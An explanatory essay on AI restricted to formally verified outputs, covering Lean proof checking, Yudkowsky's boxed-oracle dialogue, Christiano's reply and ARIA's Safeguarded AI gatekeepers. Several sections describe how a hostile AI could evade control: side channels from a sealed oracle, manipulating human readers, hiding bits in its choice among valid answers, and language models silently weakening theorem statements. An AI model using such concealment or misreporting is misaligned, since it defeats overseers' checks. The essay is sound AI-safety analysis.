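# Can AI restricted to machine-checkable outputs do enough good to matter?

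## What a machine-checkable output is and what would count as decisive value

A machine-checkable output is one that an AI produces together with a formal proof or other mathematical certificate that a simple program can check. If the check succeeds, the output has a stated property, whether the AI was honest, confused or hostile. Some researchers propose using powerful AI mostly or entirely in this way. People would accept verified programs, chip designs, controllers and theorems from it, and reject anything they would have to take on trust. This is appealing because nobody yet has a dependable way to confirm that a very capable AI system has the aims its makers intended. People dispute whether the outputs this restriction allows could change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out.

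The tools come from formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program, chip or controller meets its requirements in every case the mathematics covers. It is decades older than modern AI, and for most of that time it was extremely laborious. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by one of the developers of a verified compiler. The proposal is worth considering now because AI can greatly reduce that labor. The same developer watched an AI agent write a 7,800-line proof about the compiler in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

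### One tiny program, specified and proved

Suppose someone asks an AI for a function that takes two whole numbers, a and b (zero or above), and returns the larger. The first thing to write is the specification, the precise statement of what the output must do or must never do. Three conditions are enough here:

1. The result is at least a.
2. The result is at least b.
3. The result equals a or equals b.

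The third condition is easy to forget. Without it, a program that returns a + b would pass.

A correct program returns b if a ≤ b and returns a otherwise. The proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers by splitting them into two cases. When a ≤ b, the program returns b, which is at least a by assumption, trivially at least b, and one of the two inputs. When a > b, the program returns a, and the same reasoning works with a and b swapped. There are no other cases, so the program meets the specification.

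Now suppose the AI submits this by mistake instead: if a ≤ b, return a; otherwise, return b. In the first case, the proof has to show that a is at least b, using only the fact that a is at most b. That doesn't follow, since a could be 1 and b could be 2. However long the proof is, it must therefore contain a step that the rules of logic don't allow. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal logic, so it rejects the submission at that step. It doesn't need a counterexample or any information about the program's purpose.

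Ordinary testing would catch that slip too. But it would probably miss a program that is correct except that it returns 0 when a is 48,611 and b is 907,203. If each input is a 64-bit number, there are 2^128 possible pairs, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros, which is far too many to test. A proof has to cover every input, so the extra branch would create a third case, where the proof would have to show that 0 is at least 48,611, which is false. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) makes the general point about AI-written code that a sufficiently adversarial system can fit its output to any fixed set of tests.

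Specifications for real software are harder to write than three lines about two numbers. Still, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that writing one is much quicker than writing the proof by hand, and a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. De Moura, who created the proof system Lean, describes an AI that rewrote zlib, a very widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data at every compression level, for anything under a gigabyte. The theorem doesn't cover whether the compressed file is any smaller, because a proof establishes only what its specification states, which may be less than what people want. The physicist Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, uses the word "vericoding" for an arrangement in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program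 and the proof, and a small program checks the proof.

### Why checking is cheap when proving is hard

A formal proof is, roughly, a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A program can check a proof by going down the list, but finding one requires repeatedly choosing the right next step from an enormous number of possible ones. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists.

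A small example shows the asymmetry. An integer n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, so the right k can serve as a certificate that n is odd. In the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura submits a proof that 3 is odd with k = 2. Lean computes that 2 × 2 + 1 is 5 and rejects the proof. The arithmetic is the same no matter who supplied k or how they found it.

The gap persists at scale. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, contains more than 200,000 theorems from about 750 contributors. The fastest checker listed in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* checks the entire library, 112 million lines in exported form, in 63 seconds. A slower checker, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, takes about 37 minutes to check the library and rejects many small invalid proofs in around a millisecond each.

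The verdict is reliable because the checker is small and separate from everything that produces proofs. Lecture slides from the ITP School (2023), a summer school on theorem proving, trace this principle to two traditions. In one, named after the Dutch mathematician de Bruijn, the prover writes out a full proof for a simple, independent checker. In the other, every step of reasoning passes through a small logical core. Lean's core, or kernel, is a few thousand lines long, so a person can audit it. Anyone can also write a rival kernel. Lean (2026) lists versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, on the reasoning that a disagreement between two of them about a proof reveals a bug. The prover can be arbitrarily large, opaque and untrustworthy without making the verdict less reliable.

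### What people still have to trust

Every guarantee depends on some things being right that the proof does not cover, which together are called the trusted base. For the small function above, the trusted base includes the three conditions, the logic, the checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions (unless someone has verified that too) and the processor that runs them.

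Checking a proof takes more care when the prover may be hostile. Lean's official manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to deceive the user or compromise the computer, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a strict procedure in which a person first writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the AI's proof inside a sandbox, exports it, replays it through the kernel and confirms that the theorem proved is the one the person wrote. The last step is there because language models sometimes weaken a statement, without saying so, to make it easier to prove. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox, the tool and the person who wrote the statement.

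The kernel is on that list because it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, and Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug. The strict procedure was also vulnerable, according to Lean's release notes (2026). De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) reports that his team pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report, and that the false proof had also passed a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Up-to-date versions of Lean and the independent checker both reject it. A checker's acceptance is therefore extremely strong evidence but not quite certainty, and it is weaker evidence when a capable AI is looking for flaws in the checker.

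### Four kinds of output

Most of the debate concerns four kinds of output, and the certificate establishes something slightly different in each.

- Code: the program meets its specification on every input, for instance by never reading memory it should not touch.
- Hardware designs: the circuit does what the chip's published instruction set prescribes, whatever the inputs and internal state.
- Control policies, the rules that turn sensor readings into actions in a power grid or a drone: the system stays out of states that its designers have marked as unsafe, provided that a mathematical description of its surroundings, the world model, is accurate.
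- Mathematics: the theorem follows from the axioms. Here the specification is just the statement of the theorem.

Certificates for controllers often don't look like written proofs. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the desired state and, everywhere else, positive and falling over time. If a controller halves a drone's height error every second, the square of the error is a Lyapunov function. It drops to a quarter of its value each second, so the drone settles at the right height. Writing such a function by hand is impractical for a neural network that controls a power grid. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, suggests training an AI to find the function and using a small program to check it.

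A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner of an output convince a checker that a statement about it is true without revealing anything else. The usual illustration involves two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who suspects they are identical. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly, while someone who is guessing has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting twenty rounds right. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Cryptographers have versions of this for general mathematical statements, so a company could in principle show a regulator that its secret code meets a public specification. Ammann adds that the regulator also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system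 actually in use.

A great deal of valuable work has no certificate. No proof can show that a business plan will make money, because that depends on customers, competitors and luck. A program can check the arithmetic in the spreadsheet, but arithmetic errors aren't the main concern. Similarly, the merit of a research agenda lies in its choice of problems, which may take years to judge. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, therefore has the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. Other work is partly checkable. An AI might propose a delivery schedule and prove that it is the cheapest one within a formal model of the supply chain, but a person would still have to judge whether the model resembles the actual warehouses.

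### Three standards of value

How much good would be enough? People in this debate use at least three different standards, often without announcing which.

The strictest standard is whether an output is pivotal, meaning sufficient by itself to end the immediate danger from unsafe advanced AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the idea with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that only slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal either. The entry's list of achievements that fall short includes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving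 the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The definition is deliberately narrow to stop people from defending their favourite projects as "relevant" to survival, since almost anything can be relevant through a long enough chain of possibilities.

Not everybody accepts the standard. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humanity could reach safety through many acts by many institutions, with less extreme risk-taking than a single decisive act would involve. A commenter on *pivotal acts means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the term "pivotal act" draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions, and that complex systems mostly don't become safer through heroic interventions.

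Those objections point towards a weaker standard, material contribution, which requires a large reduction in the chance of catastrophe when combined with other measures. If secure software helped to reduce the chance from 20% to 12%, that would qualify, even though serious danger would remain. But "large" is vague, and it can be hard to decide how much credit each measure deserves for a combined effect. Suppose a hostile AI could seize a power station either by hacking its computers or by bribing its staff. Perfect software might then achieve very little alone but a lot once the bribery had been dealt with, so two careful people could credit it with very different amounts.

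The weakest standard, merely profitable, requires only that the outputs be worth paying for, whether or not they affect the danger. Outputs that meet only this standard could still be worth a lot. De Moura cites a 2022 estimate that poor software quality costs the American economy $2.41 trillion a year, and preventing even 1% of that would save about $24 billion a year. Ammann claims value under two of the standards, hoping for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year and for a society that is harder to damage.

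Much of the disagreement about certified outputs comes from people applying different standards to the same facts. Suppose AI rewrites the software of every hospital, bank and power grid, with proofs that rule out the most common ways of breaking in. One person considers this irrelevant because companies would keep building superintelligence as before. Another considers it one of the best things anyone could do because they expect it to leave a rogue AI or a terrorist with far fewer ways to cause a disaster. A third considers it valuable because customers are delighted with it. The three could all agree about what would happen. Evidence can help where they disagree about that, for instance over how many of those disasters begin with a software flaw.

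## The view that an AI limited to proofs would be safe but useless

The case against restricting AI to proofs goes back to a short, unfinished dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the mid-2010s. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation then working mainly on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the aims its makers intended. In the dialogue, Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, because it seems much safer than an AI that acts in the world. Bob, who roughly represents Yudkowsky's views, keeps finding ways the oracle could go wrong, and each time Alice adds another restriction.

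One of Bob's first complaints is that an oracle is less useful than an AI that acts. An AI that could build molecular-scale machines might protect people from the next superintelligence, at least for a while. An oracle can't do that unless someone asks it how to build the machines, and then restricting it hasn't achieved much. So Alice has to show that her oracle is much safer, or much easier to build, than an AI that acts.

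### From an oracle to a single bit

The two of them then go through these steps:

1. Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and only a radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on currents in the computer's circuits, which the AI might learn to manipulate.
2. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the person who reads the answers.
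3. She doesn't tell it that humans exist. Bob thinks it could work out an awful lot from its own code.
4. She cuts each answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives, so that the AI can't send extra information through its timing. Bob asks what anyone could do with so little.
5. She would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that an AI with the wrong goals could use its answer to steer the world towards a hostile AI.
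6. She has the AI produce only proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A checker returns 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and then thermite destroys it. Nobody ever reads the proof.

Bob agrees that this last system, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, "might actually work". His reason is that a hostile AI has less control over the oracle's answer than over the answer to the question about policies, though both are one bit. The AI can recommend whichever policy suits it, but it can't get a 1 for a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms unless the checker is faulty. The most it can do is withhold a proof, so people would learn something from a 1 and almost nothing from a 0.

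Alice is delighted, but Bob adds that the system is now useless.

### Knowing which theorem to ask for

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem, follows from the axioms. Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the oracle could take mathematics beyond what humans would manage in two hundred years, and he doesn't really dispute this. He says some fields would be decades ahead with such a device, but MIRI's own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers spent most of their effort thinking up theorems and had hardly ever known exactly which one they wanted to prove.

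For example, one of MIRI's problems concerned "tiling agents", AIs that build successors and need good grounds for trusting them to keep the same goals. Before anyone can prove a theorem about this, someone has to define an agent, a goal and trust in a way that fits real AI systems. If the definitions are wrong, the oracle's answer is useless, however difficult the proof was. Choosing the problem is a bottleneck in plenty of other research too, though Bob's estimate of a week or a month is one organisation's impression of its own unusual work.

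So Alice proposes that the oracle could also suggest theorems, for instance by showing people what a tiling agent should look like. This makes Bob very worried, because the AI would choose all of the thousands of bits in a framework for building other AIs. It could propose a design with a valid proof that every successor keeps the original goals. But the design might also include a decision rule that makes the finished system give in to blackmail, or chase any promise of a large enough reward, however improbable (a weakness that philosophers call Pascal's mugging). Anyone who knew about the flaw could take control of the system. The proof would still be valid, because the theorem doesn't cover blackmail. People would have to spot the flaw themselves, relying on their own judgment against something much cleverer than they are.

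Most current proposals for certified outputs fall somewhere between the provability oracle and this last suggestion. In vericoding, a person chooses the specification in advance but runs the AI's program instead of destroying it. This makes the output much more useful, but it also gives the AI more opportunity to cause harm, since many different programs can meet the same specification. Neither half of Bob's verdict automatically applies to a verified program, because it is less safe than a single bit from a checker that no longer exists and it might not be useless.

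### The broader claim in *AGI Ruin*

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky goes much further than the dialogue. He claims that a very powerful AI has no pivotal output that humans could make safe by checking it first.

He argues that if the most careful developer builds a weak, harmless AI, that won't stop a less careful one from building a dangerous AI some months later. Preventing that would take something drastic. His example, which he calls a mild overestimate of the power required, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. People can't do anything like that now, so the AI would have to use knowledge they lack, and without that knowledge they couldn't foresee everything its plan would do. Even an honest blueprint might not help. People in the thirteenth century, he says, could be shown a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see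 why the air comes out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics.

In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky that MIRI published, an anonymous participant suggested that an AI could explain itself, and that people could check its arguments or proofs without having to come up with them. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence writing English for human readers could persuade them of falsehoods, and could probably manipulate them in ways that nobody would understand even afterwards, so they would need to trust it before they dared to read its explanation.

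This is a good reason to keep people away from the proof, as Alice's final design does. A proof checker doesn't process English, so it can't be persuaded. It can have bugs, as Lean's kernel did in July 2026, but a few thousand lines of code are much easier to secure than a human mind.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

The dialogue and the essay support a single argument, which goes roughly like this:

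1. An output is pivotal only if it stops everybody else from building a catastrophic AI, and that takes a great deal of power. (This applies to human and machine checking alike.)
2. An output that powerful relies on facts about the world that the AI knows and people don't. (This also applies to both.)
3. People therefore can't work out its consequences by inspecting it, and a hostile AI could deceive them if they tried. (This concerns human checking only.)
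4. A proof checker can confirm only that the output meets a formal statement, and nobody knows how to write a statement that a pivotal output would meet and that would make it safe to use. (This concerns machine checking only.)
5. So no output is both pivotal and safely checkable.

*AGI Ruin* argues mainly for the first three premises, so its conclusion covers only what humans can check. Without the fourth premise, the argument does not apply to certified outputs.

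The second premise matters for machine checking whenever the output acts on the physical world. Suppose an AI supplies a DNA sequence and a proof that the resulting protein is harmless. The proof has to assume a model of human biology. If only the AI knows the important facts, people must either trust its model or use their own, which leaves those facts out. A compression program raises this difficulty far less, since people designed the computer it runs on and can describe it precisely.

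The usual argument for the fourth premise is that writing the statement would be most of the work. One of Yudkowsky's stock examples is asking an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without destroying the world. Stating this as a theorem would require a mathematical description of the world, a way to calculate each action's consequences, and a definition of a good outcome. Anyone who had all three would already have solved most of the alignment problem and could probably design a safe AI directly.

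That argument is persuasive about theorems of the form "this AI is safe", but weaker about theorems in general, because some simpler statement might matter enormously. Yudkowsky accepts this. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post from April 2022, quotes him as saying that if proving theorems could save the world, it would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He also thinks that an AI limited to formal proofs might be considerably easier to build safely, but he doesn't know of a theorem whose proof would save the world.

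### Christiano's reply about verification

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, responded to the essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He considers the claim that humans couldn't verify an AI's most important contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development. For example, recognising a good computer science paper takes less skill than writing one, and a buyer can test a new chip without being able to design it.

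He also rejects the first premise's focus on a single decisive act. AI systems could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, by convincingly demonstrating unsafe AI behavior, and by using up the opportunities that a rogue AI would otherwise exploit to grow. The total effect could be large even if none of these were decisive on its own.

The point about verification seems right for ordinary research, where most people aren't trying to deceive the reviewer, but it's less convincing when the author is a hostile superintelligence. Even an honest author's mistake can get past expert readers. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Checking may also take too long, even if it's easier than generation. If an AI's design represents 10,000 years of human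 work, and checking it is a hundred times easier than producing it, the check takes a century of human work.

Formal proofs avoid both difficulties. Anyone who tried to write out Kempe's argument for a proof checker would have got stuck at the faulty step, and a checker can go through millions of lines in a minute. But Christiano wasn't defending a restriction to proofs, and his reply makes one look less necessary, because people who can reliably judge most of an AI's research have less reason to reject everything that lacks a certificate. The restriction appeals most to someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about human checking but not his pessimism about finding useful statements to prove.

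In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later critic guesses that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, and says that adopting this one belief would bring their own view of AI mostly into line with his. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight DeepMind researchers gave their views on each of Yudkowsky's points. They largely agreed that a powerful AI would search through options that people can't foresee, but his claim about checkable outputs was among the most controversial. They recorded two objections to it, both of which Christiano had also made: verification is easier than generation, and the idea of a pivotal act is misguided.

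### Twenty uses for a proof oracle

Another kind of reply is to look for useful theorems. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, another forum post, lists twenty uses related to alignment, including encryption that quantum computers can't break, a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", and a solution to the alignment problem. Its imaginary oracle takes a problem stated about as carefully as a math competition question, translates it into a formal specification, proves it and writes a summary for humans.

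Commenters objected that the translation is the hard part. An ordinary theorem prover needs a formal statement to begin with, and an AI that could produce one for most of these problems would be far more than a theorem prover. (The summary for humans also brings back the channel that Alice had gone to such trouble to close.)

The nineteenth item shows how an answer can be proven correct and still be useless. It asks for the trading algorithm that makes the best returns when tested on past financial data. Suppose the data are the price of one share on four days: £100, £90, £120 and £110. A trader starts with £900 and can hold either cash or shares. The price rises only once, from £90 to £120, so the best strategy is to buy ten shares on the second day and sell them on the third, which turns £900 into £1,200. This is easy to prove, and a checker would accept the proof. But the winning algorithm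 is just "buy on day two, sell on day three", which doesn't help the trader decide what to do on day five.

The theorem was easy to state because it was about past prices, but the trader cares about future ones. A theorem about future prices needs a mathematical model of how they will move, including how other traders will react once the algorithm starts to make money. The proof would then show only that the algorithm is the best one if the model is right, and finding a good model was always the hard part of beating the market.

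The fourteenth item, proving the Collatz conjecture, has no such problem, because the conjecture is completely specified. It holds that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it's even or triple it and add one when it's odd, you will always reach 1. But the only reason the post gives for seeking a proof is that it might lead to new mathematics, some of which might be useful for alignment. Bob refuses to count indirect benefits of this kind.

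For many of the twenty items, either the benefit would be direct but nobody can state the theorem, or the theorem is clear but the benefit is remote. Encryption is an exception, since cryptographers have precise definitions of security and the benefit is obvious. The person who wrote the list estimated that only two or three of the uses would be practical with the AI systems that come before superintelligence, and meant the list only to refute the idea that a mathematical prover wouldn't help at all.

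### How far the argument reaches

If certified outputs have to be pivotal to count, Yudkowsky's argument is strong. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to answer it, but the result isn't encouraging. The plan is to make $100 billion or more with an AI that proves theorems, spend it on an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research, and then win support for a worldwide ban. A commenter replied that this is two plans, one for getting rich and another for saving the world with a lot of money, and the proposer agreed. The AI contributes mainly to the first plan. The agency would also use the AI to attack common forms of encryption and find unknown software flaws, but the ban itself would depend on diplomacy. That a few people failed to find a pivotal theorem doesn't show that none exists, but anyone who wants to rely on one should be able to name it.

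Nothing in the argument counts against certified outputs being profitable. Bob himself grants that some fields would leap ahead by decades.

The argument offers little evidence about whether an AI limited to proofs could make a material contribution. Bob dismisses the general advance of mathematics as one more thing added to a big pool. That is a reason to deny that it's pivotal, but it doesn't show how much it would add. His only evidence about the size of the contribution is MIRI's experience, which comes from a field where people didn't know what they wanted to prove. In software, people often do know. Programmers already want a theorem stating that a web browser never reads memory it shouldn't touch, and they want the same theorem for thousands of other programs, but they have lacked the labor to prove it.

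## The view that certified outputs could protect society from dangerous AI

Yudkowsky asks for one theorem that would save the world, while other researchers hope that many modest theorems, about firewalls, operating systems and water pumps, would make the world much harder to wreck. They think that only proof can keep out an attacker who finds every flaw, and that AI will make proofs easy enough to produce to protect most of what such an attacker would want to control.

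### Security against an attacker who finds every flaw

Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro make the argument about attackers in *Provably safe systems* (2023). By Gödel's completeness theorem, if a statement holds in every situation that a set of axioms allows, it can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof exists that strangers can't get into it, there must be some way in. A human attacker might never find it, but a sufficiently capable AI may well, and a malicious one will use it.

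For example, suppose the maker of a keypad lock with a four-digit code claims that it opens only for 4071. Someone could try all 10,000 codes, and if only 4071 worked, the list of results would prove the claim. So if no proof exists, at least one other code must open the lock.

This is right, but a proof can exist without anyone having found it. A device with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10^301 possible states, so nobody could list them all, and a shorter proof might be extremely hard to find. Many systems that nobody has proved secure could therefore be perfectly secure. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that nobody would know which ones. Without proofs, people have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake.

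A proof also can't help if the property people ask it to guarantee is too weak. The pair mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Even a lock proven to open only for the right code would have opened for anyone who guessed eight zeros.

They would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus and spread it by drone. Machines would block the plan at every stage, because data centres wouldn't run uncertified programs and drones wouldn't take off without a proof of safety. Replacing the equipment would be enormously expensive, but they think it would be worth it. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world economy produced about $105 trillion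 a year at the time.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want deployed powerful AI systems to consist entirely of proved code. They expect that these systems generally wouldn't be neural networks, although neural networks would help discover the algorithms and write the code and proofs. This is far more ambitious than checking outputs, because nobody knows how to turn everything a large neural network has learned into code that people can verify.

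### Following one output through the gatekeeper

A less demanding design leaves the AI as opaque as it is today and checks its outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call a family of such designs "guaranteed safe AI". Each design has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which establishes whether the AI's output meets the specification in that model. A gatekeeper lets an output take effect only if its certificate passes the check.

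Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, which now holds 70 cubic metres.

1. Engineers write the world model. The pump delivers within 10% of whatever rate the AI sets, and the town uses between 0 and 30 cubic metres an hour.
2. They write the specification: for the next hour, the tank must hold between 20 and 95 cubic metres.
3. The AI proposes a rate of 20 cubic metres an hour and supplies a certificate. If the pump delivers 22 and the town uses nothing, the tank ends the hour at 92. If the pump delivers 18 and the town uses 30, it ends at 58. Both are within the limits.
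4. The gatekeeper checks the arithmetic and passes the command to the pump. If the AI had proposed 30, the worst case would have been 103, and the gatekeeper would have refused.
5. A monitor compares the real tank with the model. If a pipe bursts and the level starts falling faster than the model allows, the monitor gives control to a simple backup system.
6. After an hour the permission expires, and the AI has to submit a new command with a new certificate.

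The model gives a range for how much water people will use instead of predicting the amount, and the proof has to cover the whole range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behavior this way because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be a very powerful AI. The disadvantage is that the gatekeeper is too cautious. It would reject a rate of 25 even on a hot afternoon when everybody is watering the garden.

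The permission expires because models can fail. If the chance of the model failing is at most ε in each of n steps, the paper's formula guarantees at least a (1 − ε)^n probability of safety. If that chance is one in a thousand each hour, the guaranteed probability is about 98% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. A model failure wouldn't necessarily make the tank overflow, so the true risk would be much lower, but the proof would no longer show this. Safety therefore depends heavily on the monitor and the backup, and people have to trust both.

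The paper's definition also allows guarantees weaker than a formal proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Some of its examples are much easier to specify than others. When an AI translates an old program into a safer language, the specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain kinds of vulnerability. For an AI doctor, the specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases", which states a goal but gives no criteria that a checker could apply.

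### Why narrow applications might add up

Ammann argues that although each application, such as a safe water pump, is narrow, people could use the same procedure to produce an enormous number of them. In her view, the strategic value would come mainly from critical infrastructure. If power, water, communications and hospitals ran on systems that were very hard to subvert, a terrorist or a rogue AI would have fewer ways to cause a disaster. Society would then be more likely to survive its mistakes with AI and have time to correct them. She also expects relations between states and companies to be steadier, partly because they could check one another's claims without trusting each other.

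This argument largely avoids Yudkowsky's objection because Ammann wants to reduce the damage a dangerous AI could do, not to stop everyone else from building one. Her claim is therefore about material contribution. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that partial successes would be useful even if the more ambitious versions of their plan failed.

How much protection the applications provide together depends on how the attacker behaves. Suppose a rogue AI has five ways to cause a catastrophe, each with an independent 10% chance of working. If it tries all five, the chance that at least one works is 41%, and making two of them impossible reduces this to 27%. But if it has time for only one attempt, it will pick one of the remaining three, and its chance of success is still 10%. Narrow protections are worth most when they block the easiest ways to cause a catastrophe, or nearly all the ways.

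Ammann limits her claims to a range of AI capability. The least capable systems in this range could already help malicious people cause large-scale harm. More capable ones might manipulate anyone who talks to them, escape and copy themselves, or do research without human help. The range ends before an AI that could discover and exploit new physics just by thinking. Such an AI might do things that the world model assumed were impossible, which would make the proof worthless.

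She also limits the approach to systems that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She says it doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular individuals will do, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots either, because nobody can formally specify a safe conversation. These exclusions are sensible, but they include chatbots, which are how most people use AI.

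### What an AI can hide in a correct answer

When many outputs meet the specification, a hostile AI can choose among them for its own reasons. Suppose a van has to visit ten shops, and the company will accept any route shorter than 100 kilometres. If 1,024 routes qualify, the AI's choice can convey ten bits of information, because 2^10 = 1,024. In general, a choice among N acceptable solutions can convey log₂ N bits. After a hundred days of deliveries, using only routes that passed the check, the AI could have sent 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters to a copy of itself that sees the routes.

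Ammann's solution is to require a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The company could ask for the shortest route. Since a round trip is equally long in both directions, it would also need a tiebreaker, such as choosing the direction whose list of shops comes first alphabetically. If only one route then qualifies, the AI can either provide it or decline, so it conveys at most one bit. This gives people much the same protection as the single bit in Yudkowsky's dialogue, along with a useful route.

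The limit applies to each question, so a thousand questions could still leak a thousand bits. To send them, though, the AI would have to keep withholding answers, which people would probably notice. As in Alice's design, the gatekeeper also has to control when each answer arrives and destroy the proof after checking it, since one answer can have many valid proofs.

Requiring a unique answer makes the proof much harder. To show that a route is acceptable, the AI only has to add up its length, but to show that it is the shortest, it has to rule out more than three million others. The problem is worse for software. If a programmer could write each of a program's 1,000 lines in two equivalent ways, there would be 2^1000 acceptable programs, and the AI could hide 1,000 bits of information in its choice among them. Asking for the shortest program that meets the specification would help in principle,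 but proving that no shorter one exists is usually hopeless. Ammann therefore allows a weaker rule that only caps the number of hidden bits. Most verified software would need a generous cap, so its certificate would show that the program has the stated property but not that the AI had hidden nothing in it.

David Dalrymple, the lead author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, estimates that tasks with provably unique solutions could eventually account for 5–12% of GDP, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution. That would be worth trillions of dollars a year. But customers in the other nine-tenths or so of the economy would still want AI without this restriction, and companies would have a strong incentive to supply it.

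### ARIA tries to build it

Dalrymple had worried about that incentive when he started ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. His original thesis, published in February 2024, divided the work into tools for writing world models and checking certificates, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications such as balancing an electricity grid. He wanted to show enough commercial value to persuade the world's AI developers to use their most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers until society could withstand a rogue AI.

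Dalrymple used a simple game to explain why rivals might agree to accept gatekeepers. A developer that accepts them earns only a fraction of the profits from unrestricted AI until the danger is over, and the full amount afterwards. If future profits are discounted at 5.33% per year, the first ten years account for about 41% of AI's total value. Suppose the danger lasts those ten years and gatekeepers preserve 16.9% of the profits until it ends. The developer then keeps 0.169 × 41% + 59%, or about 66% of the total. Dalrymple thought that people in 2024 expected the danger to last more like thirty years, with a discount rate of 3%, for which the same calculation gives only 23%.

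At 23%, both rivals would rather race, but at 66%, by his calculations, they would be in a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by holding back, provided that each expects the other to do so. If they think unrestricted AI is fairly safe, however, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the other does.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track first, in November. It had invited bids, due by 1 October, for an £18 million award to a single non-profit organisation, whose team would work on the track until the end of 2027 (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than he expected, so ordinary frontier models would probably soon acquire many of the abilities that the grant would have paid for. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the tools. The faster progress helped the technical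 half of his case, since AI companies were doing some of the work without ARIA's money.

In 2026 ARIA dropped its planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, though existing projects continued. According to its programme page, the agency had hoped to offer a much safer alternative to the ordinary chat interface, but rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk, dual-use AI from the public. This weakens the political part of the case for gatekeepers, because if anyone can use a powerful AI directly, a gatekeeper restrains only the people who choose to use one.

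Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director, and she writes in her May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's call for proposals offered £20 million for verified software that protects important systems. In each eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and verifying software, an independent team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the result and choosing the next target. By October the agency was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

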